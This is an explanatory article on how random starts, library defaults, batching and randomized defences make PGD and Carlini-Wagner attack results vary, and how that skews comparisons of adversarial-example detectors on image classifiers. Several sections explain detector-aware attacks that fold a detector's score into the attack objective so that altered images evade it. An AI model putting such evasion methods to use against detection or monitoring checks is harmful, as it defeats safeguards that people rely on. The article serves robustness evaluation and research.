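# Run-to-run variance in PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks, and its effect on comparisons of adversarial-example detectors

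## The two attacks, the detectors and the scores

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, a program can change a photograph's pixel values by amounts a person would not notice, and an image classifier that correctly labelled the original a cat will label the altered version a truck. One response is to leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector, a second program that examines each input and flags the ones that look tampered with.

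Researchers test a detector by attacking the classifier themselves and counting how many of the altered images the detector catches. They often use projected gradient descent (PGD) or the Carlini-Wagner attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends PGD as a starting point when the limit on changes applies to each pixel separately, and Carlini-Wagner when it applies to the total Euclidean change. Both attacks are searches, and a search that starts at a random point can produce a different altered image each time it is run. A second run may fool the classifier more or less often, and the detector may score the new images differently. One detector can therefore appear to beat another partly or wholly by chance.

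### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Carlini and colleagues define an adversarial example relative to a natural input $x$ and a distance measure $D$. It is an altered input $x'$ that the classifier gets wrong and that satisfies $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ means little unless the norm, the rule for measuring distance, is also given. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes.

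CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. A common attack budget on it is 8/255 in the $L_\infty$ norm, which means that no pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by more than 8. Each image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by the full 8/255 gives an $L_2$ distance of about 1.74. An $L_2$ budget of 3.0, which also appears in recent work, allows a larger total change and lets the attack concentrate it in a few pixels.

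An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a specific wrong label, $t$. The standard forms of PGD and Carlini-Wagner assume white-box access, meaning the attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients through it.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the attack as a maximisation problem. The quantity to maximise is the loss $L(x', y)$, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the true label $y$. PGD pushes the loss up while keeping the image inside the budget. For an $L_\infty$ budget it works like this:

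1. Choose a starting image $x_0$, either the original $x$ or a random point within $\epsilon$ of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, keep only its sign, and move each value by a step $\alpha$ in that direction.
3. Project: pull any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the limit, and keep it in the valid pixel range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

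Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write the update in a general form, which for the $L_\infty$ norm becomes

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big),$$

where $B$ is the set of images within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

Suppose a pixel's original value is 100, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. If the random start puts the pixel at 103 and the gradient is positive at every step, the pixel moves to 105, then 107, then 109. The projection cuts 109 to 108, and the pixel stays there. If another run starts the pixel at 95, in a region where the gradient is negative, it moves to 93 and then to 91, which the projection raises to 92. The two runs end 16 levels apart on that pixel, both within the budget. Each step uses only the gradient's sign, so a gradient barely above zero moves the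 pixel as far as a steep one.

The number of steps varies a good deal with the purpose. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses seven steps of 2/255 to make training examples for a new detector and 80 steps to test the finished detector.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, begin from a different problem: find the smallest change that makes the classifier output a chosen label $t$. Standard optimisers handle the condition "the classifier outputs $t$" badly, so the attack swaps it for a penalty. The $L_2$ version of the attack solves

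$$\min_w \; \|x'(w) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x'(w)), \qquad x'(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1),$$

$$f(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big).$$

The first formula is a distance plus $c$ times a margin loss. The search runs over $w$ instead of the pixels. Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, every pixel of $x'(w)$ lies between 0 and 1 without clipping, which would interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next.

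The margin loss $f$ uses the logits $Z$, the raw class scores that the network computes before it converts them to probabilities. It compares the logit of the target class $t$ with the highest logit among the other classes. If the highest other logit is 6.5 and the target's is 4.0, then $f$ is 2.5 and the optimiser keeps changing the image to reduce it. Once the target's logit is 7.0 and the highest other logit is 6.9, the difference is −0.1 and the classifier already outputs $t$.

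The confidence parameter $\kappa$ sets how far the target class's logit must exceed the highest other logit before the penalty stops falling. With $\kappa = 0$, the penalty stops at zero as soon as the two logits are equal, so the search settles on an image that the classifier barely misclassifies. With $\kappa = 5$, the penalty keeps falling until the target's logit is higher by five, which yields an image that is further from the original and misclassified with higher confidence. Two papers that both report "Carlini-Wagner" may therefore have tested their detectors on quite different images if they set $\kappa$ differently.

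Carlini and Wagner minimise the objective with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step size for each variable. They also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum, which produced solutions of the same quality but more slowly.

The constant $c$ sets how much weight the attack gives to fooling the classifier relative to staying close to the original image. If $c$ is too small, the optimiser hardly changes the image and the label stays the same. If it is too large, the distance has little influence on the optimisation. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the images ended up further from the originals. The attack therefore uses binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works. It runs the whole optimisation with one value, lowers $c$ after a success or raises it after a failure,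 and keeps the closest successful image. In their comparison of candidate loss functions, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 Adam iterations in each. In 70% of cases, the smallest working $c$ gave a distance within 5% of the best they could find, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. They also describe running the search from several random points near the original image, to lower the risk of getting stuck in a poor local minimum.

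### Two goals, two ways to vary

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks into fixed-budget and minimum-norm families. PGD is a fixed-budget attack, so it is judged by whether the classifier mislabels the altered image within a given distance limit. Carlini-Wagner is a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It has no distance limit and should nearly always succeed, so it is judged by how much it had to change the image. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to report the distance for unbounded attacks, since the success rate should always be 100%.

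A second PGD run may therefore break a different number of images, such as 62 instead of 60. A second Carlini-Wagner run may break the same images at slightly different distances, such as 0.52 instead of 0.48 for one image. Researchers often apply a distance cutoff to a Carlini-Wagner run to get a success rate, which can then vary between runs too. With a cutoff of 0.50, that image counts as a success in the first run and a failure in the second.

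Success rates also depend on the denominator. Suppose a classifier gets 93 of 100 images right, and PGD then breaks 62 of those 93. Robust accuracy, the share still correct after the attack, is 31%. The attack success rate is 67% if it covers only the 93 correctly classified images, and 69% if it covers all 100 and counts the seven existing errors as successes. The formula in Cinà and colleagues averages over the whole dataset, including the existing errors. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attack only images that the classifier got right. The two-point difference is about the size of many reported improvements, so a paper needs to state which count it uses.

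### What a detector outputs

A detector turns each input into a single number, an anomaly score, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Some detectors take the score from the classifier itself, for instance from its highest class probability, on the theory that tampering leaves the classifier less sure. Others train a second network. The detector of Vashagh and Razavi-Far is a verifier that begins as a copy of the classifier and then trains further on adversarial images. Its anomaly score is

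$$A(x) = 1 - \pi_\phi(\hat{y}(x) \mid x),$$

where $\hat{y}(x)$ is the label that the classifier chose and $\pi_\phi$ is the probability that the verifier gives it. If the classifier outputs "truck" and the verifier gives "truck" a probability of 3%, the score is 0.97. The threshold sits at the 95th percentile of scores on clean images from a separate calibration set, with its own value for each predicted class. That should flag 5% of clean images. On test images the actual share came out between 5.1% and 5.6%.

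The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images that a detector flags, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial images it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. A toy example shows how the two usual summary scores account for this. The third row is for a repeat of the attack in which one adversarial image came out slightly differently.

| Images | Anomaly scores |
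|---|---|
| Clean | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 |
| Adversarial, run 1 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90 |
| Adversarial, run 2 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.55, 0.58, 0.90 |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one, a result that *Powerful Statistical Inference for Nested Data Using Sufficient Summary Statistics* attributes to Hanley and McNeil. It can therefore be calculated as the fraction of adversarial-clean pairs in which the adversarial score is higher, with each tie counted as half. In run 1, the adversarial score of 0.20 is higher than two clean scores and ties with one, which gives 2.5. The scores 0.40 and 0.55 are each higher than four clean scores, and 0.70 and 0.90 are each higher than all five. The total is 20.5 out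 of 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.82. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5.

Measuring TPR at a fixed FPR requires a threshold. If the FPR limit is 20%, the detector may flag one clean image out of five, and the threshold can go down to just above 0.30. Four of the five adversarial images score above it, so the TPR is 80%. If the detector may not flag any clean images, the threshold must be above 0.60, and the TPR drops to 40%.

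In run 2, one score drops from 0.70 to 0.58. The AUROC falls to 19.5/25, or 0.78. The TPR at 20% FPR is unchanged, but the TPR at zero FPR halves, from 40% to 20%. Real test sets are much larger, so one image matters much less, but the mechanism is the same. A strict false-positive limit puts the threshold among the few highest clean scores. With 2,000 clean images, for example, the threshold for a 1% FPR depends on the 20 highest scores. Adversarial images that score close to the threshold can cross it from one run to the next.

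The two summaries can also give conflicting results. Against a Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far had an AUROC of 64.5%, clearly better than chance. But at an FPR of 5% its TPR was only 2.7%, so it flagged adversarial images less often than clean ones. Ranking detectors by AUROC can easily produce a different winner from ranking them by TPR at 5% FPR.

A detector's score also depends on the attack. For example, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that the same detector, on the same CIFAR-10 classifier, had an AUROC of 0.982 against PGD and 0.880 against the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single signed gradient step.

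### Detector-blind and detector-aware attacks

So far the attacks have optimised against the classifier only. Such an attack is detector-blind, and whether the result also slips past the detector is a matter of chance. A detector-aware attack puts the detector's score into its own objective. For PGD the simplest way is to maximise

$$L(x', y) - \lambda A(x'),$$

with a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much evading the detector counts against fooling the classifier.

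*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) follows a 2013 paper by Battista Biggio and colleagues in drawing this distinction, and calls the two adversaries zero-knowledge and perfect-knowledge. A limited-knowledge adversary falls between them, knowing the type of detector and its training method but not its parameters. This adversary trains a substitute detector and attacks that, hoping the images will transfer to the real one.

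In one example, Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector that was a second network with a single output $Z_D(x)$, positive for "adversarial" and negative for "natural". They joined it to the ten-class classifier as an eleventh class with the logit $(Z_D(x) + 1) \cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j$, where $Z_F$ are the classifier's own logits. As long as the largest of the classifier's logits is positive, the combined network outputs "adversarial" when $Z_D$ is positive and the classifier's usual answer when $Z_D$ is negative. They then ran the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on the combined network with one of the ten real classes as the target, so that any success fooled both the classifier and the detector. On MNIST, the detector had caught 98% of detector-blind examples. The detector-aware attack succeeded every time, at a mean $L_2$ distance of 2.31, compared with 2.05 for the classifier without a detector.

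Those were small networks from 2017, but recent results look similar. In November 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four simple detectors on CIFAR-10, targeting each detector's own score, and the AUROCs fell to between 0.6% and 3.0%. A value near zero means that the detector scored the adversarial images as more normal than nearly all the clean ones. Their own verifier, trained against detector-aware attacks, kept an AUROC of 79% but missed 57% of the successful attacks at its operating threshold.

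Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying detector-blind attackers, and call resistance to them a bare minimum. That seems right for security, but detector-blind attacks have one practical advantage for comparing two detectors, because a researcher can test both on the same set of adversarial images. A detector-aware attack has to run separately against each detector, so the two are tested on different images and chance affects each result separately.

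Each detector-aware attack also needs its own tuning. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already been tested against attacks meant to be adaptive, and concluded that nobody can automate the tuning. If a detector looks strong because its attacker chose a poor loss function, repeating the attack a hundred times will produce similar results, and the small spread can make the detector's apparent strength look reliable.

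### Three kinds of variance

A detector's score can change for reasons unrelated to the attack. Distinguishing the reasons for a change matters because they need different remedies.

Attack-run variance is the variation between repeated runs of an attack with the same model, detector and inputs. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD 20 times on the same image from random starting points. The final losses clustered fairly tightly, but the end points of such runs lay about as far apart as two random points in the allowed region. The classifier may thus be about equally wrong on all 20 resulting images, while a detector that uses other features of the image has 20 different inputs to score.

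Test-sample variance comes from which images are in the test set. If a detector catches half of all adversarial images, then on random samples of 100 it will catch an average of 50, with a standard deviation of 5. With 1,000 images, the standard deviation falls from 5 percentage points to 1.6. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the same calculation for language models and points out that a score of 52 against 50 on 100 questions is no evidence of a better model, even if both models answer every question the same way each time. The binomial formula is only a model, but *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a 2021 study of ordinary classifiers, found that it matched the measured variation well.

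Training-seed variance comes from retraining the classifier or the detector with a different seed, the number that fixes a program's pseudo-random draws. This variance can be very large. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten MNIST networks with almost identical accuracy, but the networks' provable robustness at one budget had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points.

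The law of total variance, which Wang applies to language models, connects attack-run and test-sample variance. Let $S$ be 1 if the attack on image $x$ succeeds in run $r$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,r}[S] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathrm{E}_r[S]\big) + \mathrm{E}_x\big(\mathrm{Var}_r[S]\big).$$

The first term on the right is test-sample variance, which arises because some images are easier to break than others. The second is attack-run variance, averaged over images. Suppose 90% of images break in every run, 5% never break, and 5% break in half of the runs. The two terms are then 0.0569 and 0.0125. For a test set of 100 images, with independent random draws for each, the standard deviation is 2.4 percentage points from the choice of images and 1.1 from the attack, or 2.6 together. Averaging over many runs removes the attack's contribution, but only adding images reduces the contribution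 from the choice of images.

To measure one source of variation, a researcher has to keep the others fixed. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) did this for training, changing the seed of one component 200 times while all the other seeds kept their initial values. Detector papers more often change everything at once. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's 79% AUROC has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points over three seeds. The clean accuracy of the underlying classifier also differs between seeds, so each seed has its own trained model. It is therefore impossible to tell from the 2.2 points how much the AUROC would vary if only the attack were repeated.

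## Where the randomness enters: the algorithms and their code

A seed can change an attack's result only if the program draws random numbers. The published algorithms draw them in different places, the libraries most researchers use do not always follow those algorithms, and some versions draw none.

### The random start in PGD

In PGD, the starting point is normally the only random element. For an $L_\infty$ budget, the program adds to each pixel value a number drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, which takes 3,072 draws for a CIFAR-10 image. The gradient then determines each step. If the search starts at the original image instead, a second run should match the first, apart from small differences that GPU arithmetic can introduce.

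PGD without a random start is an older attack, the basic iterative method (BIM), and libraries separate the two in different ways. Foolbox lists them as separate attacks, with the random start on by default for PGD and off for BIM. Torchattacks turns it on by default for both PGD and the $L_2$ version of PGD. CleverHans has a single class for both attacks, and the random-start setting determines which one runs. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes the ART library, which implements BIM as a special case of PGD. The PGD code in SecML-Torch (*Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.advlib_attacks.advlib_pgd*) has no default, so the user has to choose. Readers of a paper that reports only "PGD" therefore can't tell whether a second run could have given a different result.

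The defaults also affect how much the final result depends on the random start. Foolbox's $L_\infty$ version takes 40 steps of $\epsilon/30$, so a pixel can travel at most $1.33\epsilon$ in a range that is $2\epsilon$ wide. If the gradient sign stays constant, a third of all pixels start too far from the limit they are moving toward to reach it, and their final values still depend on where they started. The Torchattacks default is ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. That allows $2.5\epsilon$ of travel, so with a constant gradient sign every pixel would reach the same limit from any starting point. In practice, signs change during the attack, and two starts can lead to different limits.

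An attack can start from a different point on the same image even when the seed is fixed. Programs usually draw their random numbers from one long stream, and each image gets whichever numbers come next, so shuffling the test images or running another attack first changes the starting point.

One variant of PGD has randomness in every step. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) gives each pixel its own step size, drawn uniformly between 0 and $2a$ with mean $a$, and redraws the sizes at every step. With $a = 2/255$, a pixel might move by 0.7 intensity levels at one step and 3.1 at the next. A 20-step attack on a CIFAR-10 image can use 3,072 random numbers for the start and another 61,440 for the step sizes, so switching off the random start would not make this attack repeatable.

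WITCHcraft was meant to explore more of the allowed region without the extra computation of restarts. On a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist PGD, 20 steps of WITCHcraft left a robust accuracy of 45.92%, compared with 47.04% for 20 steps of ordinary PGD. With 100 steps the figures were 45.20% and 45.29%. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, these gaps are 112 images and nine images. The comparison gives one number per attack and no spread, so the nine-image gap could easily be chance. Chiang and colleagues also found that tuning the fixed step size improved ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, so part of the 112-image gap may come from a poorly chosen step size in the baseline.

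WITCHcraft also stops as soon as the image is misclassified, so the number of steps varies from run to run and the final image tends to be only just misclassified. A detector that relies on the classifier's confidence may score such an image quite differently from one that PGD has perturbed for all 100 steps.

### Carlini-Wagner: one name, several procedures

In their 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner run extra searches from random points near the original image, which much of the later code does not do. They draw these points uniformly from a ball around the image, with a radius equal to the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. The ball shrinks when the attack finds a closer example, so a lucky early find also changes where later searches begin.

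The program *l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) starts from a change of exactly zero instead and draws no random numbers. It runs nine rounds of binary search for the constant $c$, with a separate value for each image and up to 10,000 Adam steps per round. At the start of each round, it resets the change to zero and clears Adam's record of earlier gradients. The companion program *l0 attack*, which tries to change as few pixels as possible, also starts from zeros.

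Other libraries depart further from the paper:

- Foolbox also has nine rounds of 10,000 steps and no option for a random start.
- In ART, Nicolae and colleagues replace Adam with gradient descent that searches for a good step size at each step. Their $L_\infty$ version keeps the change within a fixed $\epsilon$, so it is a fixed-budget attack, although Carlini and Wagner's own version looks for the smallest change.
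- MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* has a "fast" setting, on by default, that returns the first adversarial example found instead of the closest.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack in Torchattacks starts at the original image and omits the binary search to save time. The default is a single search of 50 steps with $c = 1$, against a maximum of 90,000 steps in Carlini's program.

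The last difference can affect a detector's score directly. If Torchattacks finds no misclassified version of an image, it returns the original, so a researcher who scores every returned image will count clean images as adversarial ones that the detector missed. After a failure, Carlini's program returns a uniform grey image, which a detector may well flag. In both cases the researcher has to remove the failures before scoring.

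One implementation, Villalba's (2020) *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_linf*, does add noise. It is an $L_\infty$ version of the attack that works on one input at a time. It sets a threshold $\tau$, penalises any change larger than $\tau$, and doubles $c$ until the attack succeeds. It then lowers $\tau$ by at least 10% and searches again from the best result so far. At the start of each search, it adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the search variable $w$. For inputs scaled from 0 to 1, it can run up to 53 searches, each with new noise, before $\tau$ falls below 1/256.

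The noise changes the starting image very little. If the program converts $w$ to pixels with the tanh formula of the 2016 paper, a standard deviation of 0.001 in $w$ corresponds to at most an eighth of one level on the 0–255 scale, whereas PGD's random start can shift a pixel by eight levels. Adam's first step moves each variable by roughly the learning rate of 0.01, which is about ten times the noise. Two runs therefore start from nearly the same point, and they end far apart only if the search amplifies the initial difference.

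| Version | Starting point | How it sets $c$ | Random draws in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's paper | Several random points in a ball | Binary search | Yes |
| Carlini's $L_2$ program | Zero change | Binary search, 9 rounds | None |
| Foolbox, $L_2$ | No random-start option | Binary search, 9 rounds | No setting for any |
| ART, $L_2$ | Original image | Binary search | None in the published algorithm |
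| Torchattacks, $L_2$ | Original image | Fixed at 1 | None |
| Villalba's $L_\infty$ program | Best result so far plus small noise | Doubling | Yes |

A seed can directly affect only the attacks in the 2016 paper and Villalba's program. It changes nothing in the others, so getting the same results from them under five seeds is not evidence that the detector's score is stable. If their results do vary, the cause must be something else, such as a retrained classifier, a new selection of test images or the GPU.

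### The same attack in different libraries

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, measured how much such differences matter. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 classifiers, and a smaller selection on four classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Each attack could use at most 2,000 passes through the classifier per image, counting forward passes, which compute the output, and backward passes, which compute the gradient.

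Their score, optimality, covers all budgets at once. As the budget $\epsilon$ grows, robust accuracy falls from the clean accuracy $\rho$ towards zero, and a better attack makes it fall sooner. Let $A$ be the area under an attack's curve up to $\epsilon_0$, and let $A^*$ be the area for an ideal attack that takes, for each image, the smallest change that any of the tested attacks found. The budget $\epsilon_0$ is the smallest at which this ideal attack breaks every image. Then

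$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

Suppose the clean accuracy is 0.9 and $\epsilon_0$ is 2.5, so that $\rho\,\epsilon_0$ is 2.25. If the ideal attack has an area of 0.90 and the tested attack has 1.10, the optimality is 1.15/1.35, or 85%. An attack that finds the smallest known change for every image scores 100%.

For the $L_2$ Carlini-Wagner attack, the results on two of the CIFAR-10 classifiers were as follows. AdvLib is another attack library.

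| Library | Optimality, undefended classifier | Optimality, classifier trained on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| Foolbox | 95.8% | 94.4% |
| CleverHans | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| ART | 84.8% | 68.8% |
| Torchattacks | 65.3% | 84.4% |

Three libraries agree closely, while ART and Torchattacks swap ranks between the two classifiers. On the second classifier, ART fooled only 61.2% of images and Torchattacks 72.9%, with no limit on the distance. Such low rates suggest that the search ended too early or used a poor value of $c$. More of the order reversed on a third classifier with a provable defence, where CleverHans scored 44.0%, below Torchattacks at 60.3%.

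The widest gap that Cinà and colleagues discuss for CIFAR-10 is between implementations of APGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its step size during the search. Under the $L_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values), optimality averaged over the five classifiers was 90.9% for the original code and 26% for the ART version. They traced the difference to the number of random starts, which was one in the original and in AdvLib but five in ART.

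More starts produced a worse attack because the number of passes was capped. APGD is a fixed-budget attack, so AttackBench ran it at ten successive budgets to find the smallest that worked, beginning with an $L_1$ budget of 10 and halving it after each success. The cap of 2,000 passes allows about 1,000 steps, or 100 per budget. If each start takes 100 steps, five starts take 500 steps at a single budget, which uses up the passes after two budgets. The ART version therefore ran out of passes before it reached the small budgets. Without the cap, the extra starts could only have helped.

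This difference comes from the implementations, so repeating the experiment would not remove it. A new seed changes where the five starts are but not how many there are, so the ART version should again score about 26%. Seed variance would be the spread of repeated scores around 26% for ART and around 90.9% for the original. AttackBench gives one score per implementation and uses no significance tests, so it has no estimate of either spread.

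The number of starts may also not explain the whole gap. The 90.9% is for APGD-$\ell_1$, a version made specifically for the $L_1$ norm. The detailed results include an AdvLib version labelled simply APGD, which averages about 81% across the five classifiers. That is still far above 26%, but it suggests that some of the gap comes from other differences in the code.

On ImageNet, AdvLib's APGD had an optimality of 97% under the $L_\infty$ norm, compared with 39.1% for the original code. The number of starts did not explain this gap. The original code's loss function was cross-entropy, the usual training loss, while AdvLib's was a ratio of differences between logits. A library that does better on one dataset can therefore do worse on another. In a 2025 summary of the benchmark, Cinà and colleagues advise practitioners to audit an attack's code before relying on it.

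A comparison of detectors can mislead if a researcher runs one library's PGD against a new detector and copies the older detector's score from a paper that used another library. The difference between the scores then includes the effect of using different libraries.

### When one image's result depends on its neighbours

Attack programs process images in batches, usually dozens or hundreds at a time, to make good use of the GPU. In principle this should not affect the results. The Torchattacks version of Carlini-Wagner has an early stop that breaks this rule. It works as follows:

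1. Before the search begins, the program sets the "previous cost" to $10^{10}$, so high that the first check cannot stop the search.
2. At each step, it adds up the squared distances of all images in the batch and, separately, all their margin losses. The cost is the first sum plus $c$ times the second.
3. Adam updates every image. For each image separately, the program keeps the closest version that the classifier got wrong.
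4. After every tenth of the total steps, or every five steps with the default of 50, the program compares the cost with the previous cost.
5. If the cost has risen, the attack ends for the whole batch and returns the best version of each image so far. Otherwise the program stores the new cost and continues.

Suppose image A has a loss of 3.0 at one check and 2.6 at the next, and the classifier still labels it correctly. It shares a batch with image B, whose loss rises from 1.0 to 1.2. The total falls from 4.0 to 3.8, so the attack continues, and a few steps later the classifier misclassifies image A. If image A instead shares a batch with image C, whose loss rises from 1.0 to 1.6, the total rises from 4.0 to 4.2. The attack then stops, and the program returns image A unchanged, as a failure.

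Up to that point, image A follows the same path in both batches. The total loss is a sum, and the terms for B and C don't depend on A's pixels, so they add nothing to A's gradient. Adam also updates each pixel separately. As long as the classifier processes each image independently, as it normally does outside training, the other images affect A only through the decision to stop.

A seed can therefore change the result of an attack that draws no random numbers. If the program that loads the images shuffles them, the seed determines which images share a batch. Changing the batch size also regroups the images, as does removing those the classifier already gets wrong. With one image per batch, the results no longer depend on the grouping, but they may differ from the batched results because the stopping rule then uses a single image's loss instead of a batch total, in which increases and decreases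 partly cancel.

The results from AttackBench suggest that this stop is triggered often. The cap allowed 1,000 steps, but the Torchattacks attack averaged between 163 and 553 forward passes, depending on the classifier. The early stop is the only line in the program that can end the search before the last step, so it probably explains why the count was so low and varied between classifiers. On the undefended classifier the average was 201, exactly the number of passes at the third check of a 1,000-step search. Cinà and colleagues ran CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, so a single early stop would have ended the search for 128 images.

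Carlini's program contains a similar test, which is off by default. When it is on, the program compares the summed loss of the batch every 1,000 steps and ends the current round if the loss has fallen by less than 0.01%. The binary search then continues with another value of $c$. Foolbox and MindSpore have early stopping on by default, though Foolbox, according to its documentation, stops once an adversarial example has been found. The documentation also cautions that images in a batch can influence each other slightly in Foolbox's Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients.

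Batching can also make an attack fail completely. In the main AttackBench results, the $L_\infty$ APGD from Torchattacks made one forward pass and no backward passes on the three CIFAR-10 classifiers with detailed results for it. Its success rates of 61.0%, 34.5% and 10.1% were just the shares of images that those classifiers already got wrong. With a batch size of one, the same library's APGD had a success rate of 100% and an optimality of 98.5%, level with the original code. A researcher who saw only the 61% might have thought the attack was moderately successful, although it had not changed anything.

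### Random targets and random test images

Programs for targeted attacks often pick the target label at random from the wrong labels. Carlini and Wagner call this the average case. In their best case, the program attacks every wrong label and reports the result for the easiest, and in their worst case it reports the result for the hardest.

The choice of target strongly affects how much an image must be changed. On MNIST, with the loss function Carlini and Wagner adopted, the mean $L_2$ distance was 1.94 for the easiest target, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. A different seed might therefore triple the change an image needs, just by drawing a different target. Averaging over 1,000 images smooths out most of this variation, but the distances for individual images still vary, and so can their detector scores. Attacking every wrong label removes the random draw but takes nine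 times as much computation on a ten-class dataset.

On ImageNet, attacking every label would have taken too long, so Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 target classes and took the easiest and hardest of those. A random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including the easiest of the 999 wrong labels. Their best-case distances for ImageNet are therefore random and usually somewhat too large.

Researchers often choose the test images at random as well. Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions on 1,000 random images, and Cinà and colleagues used 5,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set. With 5,000 images and a success rate near 50%, this sampling gives the measured success rate a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points.

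Many programs use one seed for everything, so changing it from 1 to 2 may change which images are selected, how they are batched, which targets they are assigned and where the attack starts. The effect of different images, batches or targets is then easy to mistake for attack-run variance. To avoid this, a researcher can save the list of images and targets and change only the seed for the starting points.

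AttackBench deals with part of this by computing a hash of each image, a short code that in practice is unique to it. Other researchers can use the hashes to check that they are testing the same images. Cinà and colleagues point out that papers often test on arbitrary subsets, which nobody can reconstruct without a record of the images used. Researchers can also use the hashes to compare two attacks image by image, even if the attacks processed the images in a different order.

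### Defences that are random themselves

The discussion so far assumes that the classifier always gives the same output for the same image, but some defences deliberately add noise. Randomised smoothing, for example, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Against such defences, even PGD without a random start is not repeatable, because each gradient depends on the noise. ART includes a wrapper that averages gradients over several random transformations of the image, which reduces this variation but doesn't remove it.

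A randomized classifier can also make an attack look more successful than it is. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly. If the classifier is right with probability $p$ on each submission, independently of the others, it is right all $N$ times with probability $p^N$. With $p = 0.95$ and $N = 10$, this probability is about 60%, so the attacker succeeds at least once in about 40% of cases without perturbing the image.

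The same happens with restarts. If a researcher tries ten random starts on a randomized classifier and counts an image as broken when any of them succeeds, each start brings a new random prediction as well as a new perturbation, so some of the successes will be prediction noise. To tell these from successes caused by the perturbation, the researcher can classify the final image many more times and compare how often the classifier gets it wrong with how often it gets the unaltered image wrong.

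Lucas and colleagues demonstrated the effect on randomised smoothing, with 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image. They compared it with a deterministic version that sets the same seed before each prediction, so it always adds the same noise. The random version's robust accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew, while the deterministic version's stayed constant. The random version was less robust even with 100 noisy copies per vote, as in the original defence.

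They conclude that defences should avoid randomness where possible, because a deterministic version is easier to test and about equally robust. Their results for PGD on randomised smoothing support this: the two versions had nearly the same robust accuracy once each vote used about five copies. The evidence is weaker for DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model. The random original had a robust accuracy of 88%, but the version with one fixed noise pattern had 67%. The figure was 83% with two alternating patterns and matched the original with three. A single fixed pattern may be easier for an attacker to work around, or the changing noise may have hidden weaknesses from the attack. Either way, fixing the seed of a random defence to make an experiment repeatable can change the result by 21 points.

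A detector can be random too. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that adds noise to its internal features, makes 100 predictions for each image and takes the most common label. It rejects the image if too few predictions agree. The level of agreement serves as a detector score, and it varies between runs on the same image.

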